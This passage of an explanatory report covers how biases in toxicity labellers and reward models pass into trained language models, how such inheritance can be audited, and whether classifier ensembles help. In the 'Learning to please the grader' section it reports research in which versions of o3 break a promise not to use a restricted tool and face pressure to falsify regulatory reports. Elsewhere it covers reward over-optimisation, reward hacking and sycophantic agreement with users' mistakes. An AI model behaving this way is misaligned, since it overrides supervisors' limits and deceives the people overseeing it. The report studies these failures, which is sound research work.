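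This is strong evidence of inheritance because the researchers controlled the size of the error. But they plot the effect without giving a number for it. They also fine-tuned the models on selected answers instead of using reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps writing new answers and has more chances to move towards whatever the reward model scores highly.

Very little of the bias passed through a different kind of reward model, which adds up separate grades for specific behaviours. One of its items measured whether a model treats people differently because of their gender, but no item recorded which gender benefited, so the reward model could barely represent a preference for stereotypes. This is consistent with Li and Cai's result that, in linear models, a student inherits only the errors it can represent.

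Gaebler and colleagues also used this kind of reward model to change language models' political lean. When they raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones, the fine-tuned models' answers became more conservative, even on topics left out of training. They did this deliberately, but a reward model with an unnoticed political lean would presumably have the same effect.

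A policy may learn only part of its reward model's bias. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) trained a reward model to favour a distinctive kind of answer whenever the prompt came with a marked document. The reward model's bias was about 0.5 on two datasets, but the trained policy's was only 0.08 and 0.12, or 17% and 23% as much. These percentages probably don't carry over to other training runs, because how far a given reward gap moves the policy depends on $\lambda$, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

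### A case from ChatGPT

A reward can also change behaviour in situations where the developer never applied it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. OpenAI had rewarded its models for a playful "Nerdy" personality, which users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

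The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so goblin mentions were about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in others. OpenAI applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but as goblin mentions increased during training with that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

The habit then spread to GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI discovered the cause. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the example answers it used to fine-tune the model. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI suggests a feedback loop in which models trained on the reward wrote answers that later became training data.

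OpenAI didn't train a control model without the reward, but the link is convincing because the reward favoured the same words that spread. Users and employees noticed those words because they were odd. If a reward made a model avoid a dialect, the change would probably be harder to notice, since few people would remark on missing words.

### Reward over-optimisation

Training a policy harder against a flawed reward can make its answers worse even as their scores improve, a problem called reward over-optimisation. The standard early demonstration is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI. They used one large reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, but those from the large model rose at first and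 then fell.

Shapira and colleagues' theory helps explain how a change can reverse like this. Take a behaviour that each answer either shows or doesn't, such as agreeing with a user's mistake, and let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that show it. In the notation used earlier, the best policy changes that share by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z},$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $\exp(r/\lambda)$ over answers that show the behaviour, $m_0$ is the same average over the other answers, and $Z$ is the average over all answers. When $\lambda$ is large, the direction depends on which group has the higher average reward. When $\lambda$ is small, the exponential gives so much weight to the highest rewards that a few extreme scores can decide it.

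Suppose that half of the starting model's answers correct a user's mistake, and all of these score 1. The other half agree with the mistake. Of those, 99% score 0 and 1% score 3, perhaps because they are unusually warm and confident. Agreeing answers average 0.03, so the reward model seems to favour corrections. Training with $\lambda=1$ reduces agreement from 50% to 30% of answers. Training with $\lambda=1/3$ instead raises it to 80%, and nearly all of the agreeing answers are then the kind that scored 3. A developer who had checked only the average scores would have expected agreement to fall in both cases.

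*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) makes a similar point about reward models that score each step of reasoning. A flawed step that wrongly gets a high score can become disproportionately likely, so the paper concentrates on reducing false positives. Wrongly low scores have a more limited effect, because they can only remove the probability an answer had at the start. Over-optimisation is therefore a bigger danger with blind spots than with over-flagging. Developers try to limit over-optimisation by strengthening the penalty, stopping training early or using ensembles of reward models.

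### Would a policy inherit a bias against a dialect?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a policy on a reward model with a known dialect bias and compares it with a control. The results for length and gender stereotypes suggest that a policy would inherit such a bias. It is unclear how strong the effect would be, partly because researchers have not established how reward models treat natural African American English (AAE) in full answers.

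The effect of a biased reward would also depend on the starting model. If a model already answers AAE prompts in mainstream English 99% of the time, the bias can lower the share of AAE answers by at most one percentage point. It would matter more if the model often replied in the user's dialect, or if a developer were trying to teach it to do so. Liu and colleagues' method could test this, with a reward model corrected for dialect instead of length.

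Finished models respond differently to dialect, but it's hard to tell why. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two open models about 2,200 text-completion tasks on sensitive subjects, with instructions in standard English, African American English (AAE) or Singlish, a Singaporean variety of English. With instructions in AAE or Singlish, the models almost never refused, and their answers were more negative, especially about politics and religion. A reward model that was less accurate on dialect prompts could have caused this, but so could pretraining or the examples used for instruction tuning. The study can't separate these causes because it had no versions of the models from before reward training.

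### Learning to please the grader

A policy might also learn the more general habit of working out what its grader rewards and then doing it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, and measure it by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. The grader can be a reward model, a test or a system that monitors the model in use.

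Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that tries to help its users and a model that tries to please its grader behave the same way whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore gave models false beliefs that made these two aims conflict. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped, then compared their behavior.

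They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it can't finish its coding task without that tool. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents had described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% if they had described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports the same pattern in a test where the model is under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

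The researchers also tested coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader's supposed preference more than earlier ones did. The results changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. The strength of the trend varied between tasks. All the versions come from a single training run, so the results may not apply to models that have had safety training.

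A reward-seeking model could acquire a labeller's errors without being rewarded for them. In these experiments, the models changed their coding style after training on documents about what a grader scores highly, though no grader scored them during that training. Similarly, a model trained on documents about a reward model that gives a dialect low scores might avoid that dialect, and might use it again when it didn't expect to be graded.

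## How can inheritance be audited?

Developers usually check a model for toxicity by running a classifier on its output. If that classifier is also the labeller, the check can't find the labeller's mistakes. In the invented corpus, the labeller is wrong about 20% of the AAE text and 3.85% of the standard English text, or 4.2% of all text. Suppose a developer trains a new classifier on the labeller's labels and then tests it against them. A perfect copy of the labeller would score 100%. A classifier that judged every text correctly would score 95.8% overall and 80% on AAE, so the developer would choose the copy.

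Hartmann and colleagues describe how toxicity research became a three-step loop. Researchers used Perspective's scores as training labels, both for datasets and for methods that steer language models away from toxic text. They tested models trained on these labels against Perspective's scores, or against benchmarks that Perspective had labelled. They then used Perspective to grade the systems built from its labels. Developers also filtered pretraining data with Perspective, so its errors were "invisible at both ends". Hartmann and colleagues propose that no tool should both label training data and grade the resulting models.

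Switching to another grader helps only if the new one doesn't share the old one's preferences. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, trained small models on each set of answers, and had the three large models compare the small ones. Their bias score measures how much better a small model does when the judge is its teacher, the large model whose answers it was trained on. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score on a set of hard questions was 29% with one kind of small model and 37% with another. A score of 28% would result, for example, if each small model won 64% of comparisons when its own teacher judged and 36% when the other teacher did.

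The score was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama. That doesn't show that either judge was fair, because the score only compares the two judges and would also be zero if both favoured the same small model equally.

An audit needs evidence that doesn't come from the labeller or a closely related model. Auditors can collect it in four steps: test the labeller, check what it did to each group's text, compare the trained model with a control model, and have people from the affected groups judge the output.

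### Testing the labeller

The basic test uses matched pairs of texts that differ only in dialect or in the group they mention. For dialect, the auditor also needs copies with typing errors, like those Kim and colleagues used, to distinguish bias against the dialect from trouble with unfamiliar text.

It is hard to make pairs of texts that differ only in dialect. One dataset pairs tweets in AAE with standard English versions written by crowdworkers. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, found that the crowdworkers were told to correct punctuation, replace acronyms and remove emoticons. The crowdworkers also removed swear words that they were supposed to keep. In over 10% of pairs, a search for common swear words found more in the AAE tweet than in the standard English version. A classifier that reacted only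 to swearing would therefore look biased against AAE on this dataset. The paired tweets used by Xu and colleagues and by Mire and colleagues may have the same problem.

Ideally, speakers of the dialect would write the texts. If that costs too much, Harvey and colleagues recommend a tool that applies documented grammatical rules, with native speakers checking the results. They advise against having a language model write the dialect, because language models exaggerate its features. Kim and colleagues checked that their machine-written prompts kept the original meaning, but a prompt can pass that check and still exaggerate the dialect.

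Pairs that differ in identity terms are easier to make, since the auditor can put different groups into the same sentence. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built the 3,728 short test cases in *HateCheck* this way, after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. The cases form 29 tests, each for one kind of sentence, so the results can show differences that a single accuracy figure would hide. Eleven of the tests contain only harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones. The 2020 version of Perspective caught every direct threat, but it correctly passed only 54% of positive statements about a group, 16% of sentences that quote hate to condemn it, and 4% of sentences such as "No [group] deserves to die", with the name of a group filled in.

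Comparing groups on the whole test set can still mislead, because some tests exist only for some groups. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, solved this by using only the 421 sentence templates that HateCheck fills in for all seven of its groups. Let $e_{tg}$ be 1 if the classifier gets template $t$ wrong for group $g$, and 0 otherwise. The excess error for group $g$ is

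$$\Delta_g=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\left(e_{tg}-\frac{1}{6}\sum_{h\neq g}e_{th}\right),$$

where $T$ is the set of templates. In words, it is the error rate for one group minus the average error rate for the other six on the same sentences. The auditor calculates it separately for hateful and harmless templates.

Wang and Song tested four language models as hate speech classifiers. All four were right more than 95% of the time, averaged over hateful and harmless cases. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4's explanations often described hateful sentences as personal dislike when they were about women and as an attack on a group when they were about anyone else. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic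 didn't close the gap.

Most of the apparent differences in over-flagging disappeared in this comparison. They came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck tests only for some groups. However, only 96 of the shared templates are harmless, too few to rule out a gap of several points. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. A labeller can therefore do well on it and still over-flag reclaimed slurs. Neither test set covers dialect.

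### Checking what happened to each group's text

Auditors should next take a random sample of the original training data, score it with the version and threshold of the labeller that the developer used, and compare how much of each group's text is dropped or tagged "bad". They should do this for every filter in the pipeline. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on web text that mentions people with Wikipedia pages. A list of sexual words removed 4.2% of sentences about Western women and 2.3% of those about Western men, while a quality filter removed 33.1% and 44.6%, respectively. By these figures, the word list lowers mentions of Western women relative to Western men by about 2%, and the quality filter raises them by about 21%. The paper concludes that filtering affects women most, which is true of most of the toxicity filters but not of the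 quality filters. The test counts text *about* a group, so it can't measure how the filters treat text *by* that group.

A random sample must be very large to include enough documents in a rare dialect. If 0.07% of documents are in African American English (AAE), as the dialect detector found for C4, an auditor would have to draw about 610,000 documents at random to get 430 in AAE. In practice, the auditor would use a detector to find documents that are probably in AAE and have AAE speakers check them, since dialect detectors are often wrong.

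### Comparing the model with a control

A biased labeller doesn't always produce a biased model, so the auditor has to test the model too. The most useful test items are the labeller's known mistakes. Let $M$ be a set of texts that people have judged and the labeller got wrong. The quantity to report is

$$I=E_{\text{trained}}(M)-E_{\text{control}}(M),$$

where $E(M)$ is the share of these texts on which a model makes the same mistake as the labeller, and the control model differs only in its labels.

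What counts as a mistake depends on how the labels entered training. If the labeller over-flags, a model trained on tagged text could give a harmless sentence a high probability of a "bad" tag, and a chatbot trained on a reward could refuse a harmless request in African American English (AAE). If the labeller has a blind spot, the mistake would be writing the kind of harmful text that the labeller passes. The auditor should report over-flagging and blind spots separately, because a single average could hide one of them.

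If the trained model makes the labeller's mistake on 30% of the items and the control model makes it on 12%, then $I$ is 18 percentage points. Without the control, the auditor might have attributed all 30 points to the labeller.

Some of the 18 points may come from general damage to the model, since strict filtering can make a model generally worse, as it did in the experiments by Welbl and colleagues. To check for this, the auditor can run both models on similar texts that the labeller judged correctly. If the trained model's error rate there is 14% and the control's is 10%, general damage could explain about 4 of the 18 points, leaving 14 that are specific to the labeller's mistakes.

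Two models trained on the same data can also differ by chance, because training starts from random numbers and usually shuffles the data. An auditor can't measure the size of that effect with one trained model and one control, however many texts they use. Measuring it takes several training runs of each, which is affordable for small models but rarely for large ones.

The last step is to have people from the affected groups judge both models' outputs without knowing which model wrote them. Classifier scores can't replace this step, because in the same experiments by Welbl and colleagues, Perspective's scores showed a dialect gap that human ratings did not clearly confirm. Speakers of a dialect can also notice what a toxicity score doesn't measure, such as whether a reply in AAE sounds natural or like an imitation.

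### How many texts does an audit need?

A standard formula gives the number of texts needed in each group to tell a flag rate of $p_1$ from one of $p_2$:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the rates are equal. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the test's *power*) of detecting the difference when it is real. For rates of 10% and 5%, the formula gives about 430 texts per group. Smaller gaps need many more, such as about 8,200 per group to tell 6% from 5%.

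Matched pairs can reduce the number of texts needed. If the labeller flags both versions in every pair where it flags the standard version, and flags only the AAE version in another 5% of pairs, about 155 pairs are enough. Pairing gives no advantage if the labeller's verdicts on the two versions are unrelated. The same applies when a trained model and its control answer the same items.

The formula also assumes that the texts are independent, but sentences from the same web page or template are not. If an auditor takes ten sentences from each document and the correlation between verdicts within a document is 0.2, the required number grows by a factor of $1+9\times0.2=2.8$, to about 1,200 sentences per group. Wang and Song allow for this by treating the template as the unit when they calculate margins of error, and Stranisci and colleagues do the same with documents.

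### What can outsiders do?

Anyone can test a public labeller, and anyone with access to a chatbot can compare its answers across dialects. To show that the labeller caused a difference, an outsider would also need the original training data and a control model. Comparing two companies' models is a poor substitute, since they differ in much more than their labels.

Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that most developers do not release their filtering scripts, and that newer reports tend to describe filtering in very general terms. The reports for ten of the models in their table, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, didn't mention any filtering for harm. One exception is C4, which is available in filtered and unfiltered versions, so outsiders can see what its blocklist removed and train their own models on both.

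Harvey and colleagues designed an audit for people who can only send messages to a chatbot. The auditor collects questions that real users might ask, rewrites them in several dialects, and compares the quality of the chatbot's answers. The standard for quality depends on the chatbot's job, since refusing to give a direct answer is a fault in a shopping assistant but may be correct for a tutor.

One audit tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, with 720 prompts covering six varieties of English and four levels of formality, the lowest of which included typing errors. Rufus answered prompts in African American English (AAE), Indian English and Singaporean English incorrectly significantly more often than prompts in standard English. Many of the errors came from prompts that left out the verb "to be", as AAE and Singaporean English allow. Rufus got 25 of 36 product questions without the verb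 wrong, usually by searching for other products, compared with 6 of 108 that included it, such as "Is this jacket machine washable?"

The difference between 6% and 69% is too large to be an accident of wording, but the prompts aren't independent. They cover six varieties at four levels of formality, so the 144 prompts probably come from only six questions. The audit also doesn't show why Rufus fails. A biased filter could have removed sentences without "to be" from its training data, but the software that decides when to search for products could also be the cause.

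Harvey and colleagues also built a copy of Rufus by giving another language model a set of instructions said to be Rufus's own, which let them send prompts automatically. The copy and the original agreed more than 90% of the time on whether to express uncertainty. This is limited evidence that they behave alike, because two chatbots that each express uncertainty 5% of the time would agree on about 90% of prompts by chance. The copy also can't be used to study inheritance, because it runs on a model with different training data.

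### Small training runs

A developer who can't afford a second large model can train two small ones, one with the labels and one without. Companies already use small training runs like these, called proxy runs, to choose training data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how well proxy runs predict larger ones in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* They trained small models on 23 versions of pretraining data, ranked the versions by the models' loss, and compared the ranking with that of larger models whose settings they had tuned for each version.

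With ordinary settings, the rank correlation was below 0.75, where 1 means identical rankings. In one comparison, slightly raising the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model's internal numbers) reversed the ranking of two datasets. With a learning rate 10 to 100 times smaller than usual, the correlation rose above 0.92.

This is encouraging for audits that measure loss, although the largest model had only about a billion parameters. It is less helpful for audits that measure behaviour. A model trained at a tiny learning rate may write too poorly for anyone to judge its dialect. A model's writing can also be heavily biased even when the gap in loss is small. Wang and colleagues ranked datasets by general performance, so nobody knows whether small models predict a large model's dialect errors equally well. An auditor could train small models at several sizes and learning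 rates and check whether the gap between the trained model and the control keeps the same sign.

### Tracing behaviour to training data

Another approach, data attribution, estimates which training texts caused a finished model's behaviour. Most methods compare how a training text would change the model's weights with the change that would make the behaviour more likely. The auditor needs the training data and access to the model's weights, but doesn't need a control model.

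Attribution methods have had mixed results so far. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they could find fewer than 100 unsafe examples hidden among 10,000 harmless ones. No method was best on all of the benchmark's tasks, and ordinary classifiers sometimes did as well or better. Performance fell substantially when the harmless examples included safe replies to harmful requests. Using a classifier to find the unsafe examples would also bring back the circular evaluation the auditor is trying to avoid.

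Finding the documents behind a general tendency seems to be harder still. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes an attempt to trace toxic output in a small model. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the 10% of documents that a standard method ranked highest reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. The ranking gave too much weight to common words such as "the", and it scored whole documents when only a few words in them were toxic. Scoring individual tokens and discouraging the model from learning roughly 2% of them cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level.

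Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found a similar problem when they trained a model on invented facts, which let them know which documents had taught it each fact. An attribution method called TRAK found the source about 90% of the time when one document taught a fact, but fewer than 10% of the sources when 50 documents did. A keyword search did well throughout, helped by the distinctive names in the invented facts. The attribution methods improved by 35 to 72 percentage points when the researchers counted only each document's highest-scoring tokens and stopped giving less weight to tokens that the model already predicted confidently.

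A dialect bias is more like the fact taught by 50 documents, but it probably comes from millions. Bias caused by filtering is harder still to trace, because the text responsible was removed before training. Attribution can estimate the effect a removed document would have had only if the developer kept a copy. Matlin and colleagues argue that an attribution score shows at most which data contributed to a behaviour, and that finding out whether changing the data would help requires a controlled experiment. An auditor could use attribution to choose which text to change, but would still need to train a model without that text.

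### Keeping records

Much of an audit depends on records that only the developer can make. For each labelled dataset, a developer should record the labeller's exact version, the date, the threshold and how the software split long documents. The most useful record is the score of every document, including those dropped, along with a sample of the dropped text. *Apertus* sets a good example by stating its threshold and publishing its toxicity classifiers, so outsiders can score text as the developers did.

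This will soon be impossible with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets. They collected the scores between 22 May and 28 August 2026, and recorded when they scored each text in place of a version number. The archive contains identifiers and scores but not the texts. Users must get the texts from the original datasets, and some social media posts may no longer be available.

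Where a dataset has human labels, an auditor can use the archive to list texts that people called harmless and Perspective scored as toxic, and use that list as the set $M$. The archive can't score new sentences, so anyone who still has access to Perspective and wants scores for new matched pairs has until 31 December to get them. The scores also come from the 2026 version of Perspective, while a corpus filtered in 2021 reflects the different mistakes of an older version.

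### What if people disagree about the right label?

An audit that counts the labeller's mistakes needs known right answers, but people disagree about the right answers for many texts. The two students who judged web sentences for Stranisci and colleagues agreed on 85% of them. Because both kept most sentences, they would have agreed on about 72% by chance, and their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46. The annotators for Röttger and colleagues' HateCheck reached 0.93 on a similar measure, partly because the researchers had left out contested material such as jokes. HateCheck therefore gives clear results on easy cases but doesn't test the contested ones.

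Some apparent mistakes reflect a difference in definition more than a fault in the models. Wang and Song found that all four of their models got the same item wrong 9.5 times as often as expected by chance. Many of these items were abuse aimed at an individual, which the models counted as hate speech but HateCheck doesn't.

Matched pairs partly avoid disagreements over what should be flagged. If two sentences mean the same thing and a labeller flags only one, the labeller is inconsistent under any definition. This works for "I saw him yesterday" in two dialects, but not for a reclaimed slur, whose meaning depends on who is speaking. Comparison with a control model also helps, because subtracting one model's error rate from the other's cancels out any disagreement over definitions that affects both equally.

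For the remaining cases, Hartmann and colleagues recommend recording who disagreed instead of averaging the answers. An auditor can then calculate $I$ separately from each group's judgments. If it is 15 points for AAE speakers and 12 for other annotators, the disagreement hardly matters. If it is 15 and −2, the groups disagree about whether the labels did any harm, and a larger sample won't settle that.

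## Do ensembles of classifiers reduce the problem?

A developer who doesn't trust a single classifier can use several and combine their labels. This combination, called an ensemble, works well when its members make different mistakes. If they all learned to over-flag a dialect for the same reason, they will tend to be wrong about the same texts.

### What averaging and voting can fix

Suppose a developer averages the scores of $k$ labellers. On a given kind of text, such as harmless AAE, each labeller's error has a constant part, the bias $b$, and a part that varies from text to text with variance $\sigma^2$. If the varying parts of any two labellers have correlation $\rho$, the average score has a mean squared error of

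$$b^2+\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

The second term is the variance of the mean. The variance of the sum of $k$ scores consists of $k$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $k(k-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$, and averaging divides this total by $k^2$. With uncorrelated errors, five labellers reduce the variance to a fifth of a single labeller's. With a correlation of 0.6, they reduce it only to 68%, and adding more labellers cannot bring it below 60%. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the labellers share.

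Voting has similar limits. In the invented corpus, the labeller flags 20% of harmless AAE and 3% of harmless standard English, and misses 20% of toxic text. The table shows the results of voting with three such labellers.

| Rule | Harmless AAE flagged | Harmless standard English flagged | Toxic text missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, flag if any does | 48.8% | 8.7% | 0.8% |
| Independent errors, majority vote | 10.4% | 0.3% | 10.4% |
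| Independent errors, flag only if all do | 0.8% | under 0.01% | 48.8% |
| Identical errors, any of these rules | 20% | 3% | 20% |

The rule that flags the least harmless text also misses the most toxic text, so no rule minimizes both errors. A majority vote reduces both, but only if the classifiers' errors are at least partly independent. If the three classifiers always give the same label on 60% of texts and label the rest independently, a majority vote still flags 16.2% of harmless African American English (AAE) texts.

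A majority vote also makes AAE about 39 times as likely as standard English to be flagged, up from about 7 times, because it removes nearly all the errors on standard English. But the make-up of a filtered corpus depends on the gap between the pass rates, which narrows from 17 percentage points to 10, so an audit that reported only the ratio would make the ensemble look harmful.

Voting helps much less when each labeller is wrong nearly half the time. The classifier that Sap and colleagues trained flagged 46.3% of harmless AAE tweets. Three classifiers with that error rate and independent errors would still flag 44.5% by majority vote. If each one flagged 60%, the vote would flag 64.8%, which is worse than using one alone. A very strict threshold, like the one Korbak and colleagues used for tagging, could easily produce a 60% rate.

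Many developers already use an ensemble without calling it one. A pipeline that applies a word list, then a toxicity classifier, then a quality filter drops a document if any of them rejects it. Of the three rules, this one over-flags the most.

### Ensembles of reward models

Most experiments with ensembles have been about reward over-optimisation, not dialect. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five small reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement.

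They then had a language model write up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score. By the large model's scores, the ensembles improved the final result by about 30% over a single reward model. When they flipped a random quarter of the training labels, the improvement was about 75%. With these labels, taking the mean still led to over-optimisation, but the two more cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the answers noticeably worse.

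These results provide little evidence about systematic errors, because the labels were flipped at random and the large reward model's scores were treated as correct. If that model scored text lower for being in African American English, the experiment would have counted those lower scores as correct.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used preferences from people for two of their three tasks and found more problems. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, and made five reward models from each. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. For summarising Reddit posts, they used each kind of ensemble, and a single reward model, to pick the best of several summaries, then compared the chosen summary with one from the starting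 model. The chosen summary won 90% of the time when the ensemble's members had different pretraining, 87.3% when they differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% with a single reward model.

The judge in that comparison was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of the ensemble's errors. Judgments from a separate language model also favoured the ensembles but showed more over-optimisation.

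After reinforcement learning, the policy showed five habits that the ensembles did not prevent. In one task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists. After training on the ensemble's reward, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length on one task. On another, where the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training makes the policy's answers so unlike the preference data that all the reward models misjudge them in the same way.

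The researchers also had to deal with offsets in the reward models' scores. An offset cancels out when a policy trains on one reward model, but if each member of an ensemble has a different offset, the lowest or median score is meaningless. They fixed this by adding a training term that kept the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

Running five reward models takes a lot of compute. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) averaged the models' weights (their internal numbers) instead of their scores, which produces a single reward model that takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals. In their summarisation experiment, a language model compared a policy trained on an average of six reward models with one trained on the best single reward model, and preferred the former in 79.4% of comparisons.

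Weight averaging is good at removing errors that only some training runs make. In a simplified model, Ramé and colleagues consider a feature that each run learns to use with probability $p$. Averaging the runs' scores gives the feature a weight proportional to $p$, while averaging their model weights gives it $p^2$. A feature learned in one run out of five therefore gets a weight of 0.04 instead of 0.2, but one learned in every run keeps a weight of 1. If every run learns to give lower scores to a dialect, weight averaging makes that bias more prominent relative to rarer errors. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for length, since the average will probably rely on it if every member does.

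### What has newer work added?

Theoretical work is consistent with these experiments. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that a policy trained on a large enough ensemble of reward models does as well as one trained on the true reward, provided the reward models' errors are unbiased. The problem persists if the reward models share errors.

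*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that judges share. A shared offset that is the same for every answer does no harm, but a shared error that depends on the answer can still be exploited. Disagreement between judges reveals only the errors that differ between them, so a developer who sends disputed cases to human reviewers would not find the mistakes that every judge makes.

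In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), using several language models as evaluators did not prevent over-optimisation. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator, but in both cases it kept rising late in training while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell. The policy had apparently learned to produce answers that all the evaluators rated highly.

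None of these experiments measured dialect. The closest evidence is the test by Mire and colleagues, in which each of the 17 reward models scored mainstream English higher, on average, than machine-translated AAE. Averaging the 17 scores would keep that bias. When every model scores the mainstream version of a text higher, the median and lowest scores are also higher for that version. An ensemble might do better on AAE written by people, where the models differed in which version they scored higher, because opposite biases can cancel if the scores are on comparable scales.

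The cautious rules could also create a dialect bias that no member has. Suppose five reward models give two equally good answers, one in AAE and one in standard English, the same score on average, but disagree more about the AAE answer because their training data contained little AAE. Let the variance of their scores be 1 for the AAE answer and 0.25 for the other. Subtracting half the variance from the average score, the setting that worked best for Coste and colleagues, puts the AAE answer 0.375 points behind. Taking the lowest of the five scores puts it about 0.58 points behind on average, if the scores follow a bell curve. With $\lambda=0.5$, a gap of 0.375 lowers the policy's probability of giving the AAE answer from 50% to 32%. These numbers are invented, but a developer could check for the effect by comparing how much an ensemble's members disagree on each dialect.

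### How often do different language models make the same mistake?

Developers increasingly use general language models as labellers, so an ensemble might combine models from several companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how independent such models are by comparing the answers of 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, against 33% expected from random guessing. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

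Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often, but choosing models from different companies did not guarantee independence. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and design. They note that Goel and colleagues (2025), using a different measure of similarity, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

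Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys. If the key is wrong, two good models will agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong. But the pattern also appeared when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, with human ratings as the standard.

Shared errors can make an ensemble's vote less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model correctly answered 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote can also be less accurate than the best model because weaker models outnumber it, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

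These agreement rates don't carry over directly to toxicity labels. When the only choices are "good" and "bad", two labellers that are both wrong always agree, so the useful measure is how often they are wrong together. In Wang and Song's hate speech test, all four language models failed the same items far more often than they would have by chance, and a vote among them would not have corrected those errors.

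### Labellers with the same ancestry

Perspective, Detoxify and the toxicity classifier behind the Dolma corpus may share mistakes, even though different teams built them and Dolma's uses a much simpler method than Detoxify's. Stranisci and colleagues report that Dolma's developers trained their classifier on Jigsaw's data, as Detoxify's makers did. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Detoxify therefore also inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. If Jigsaw's annotators labelled friendly swearing as toxic, all three classifiers could have learned that mistake. It would then be part of the shared bias $b$ in the formula, which averaging the three doesn't remove.

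An ensemble of classifiers trained on the same data might still remove some dialect errors. When Kim, Choi and Kim trained safety filters without any dialect examples, the size of the dialect gap varied a lot between training runs. Averaging several runs could reduce the part that varies, but not a tendency that all the runs share.

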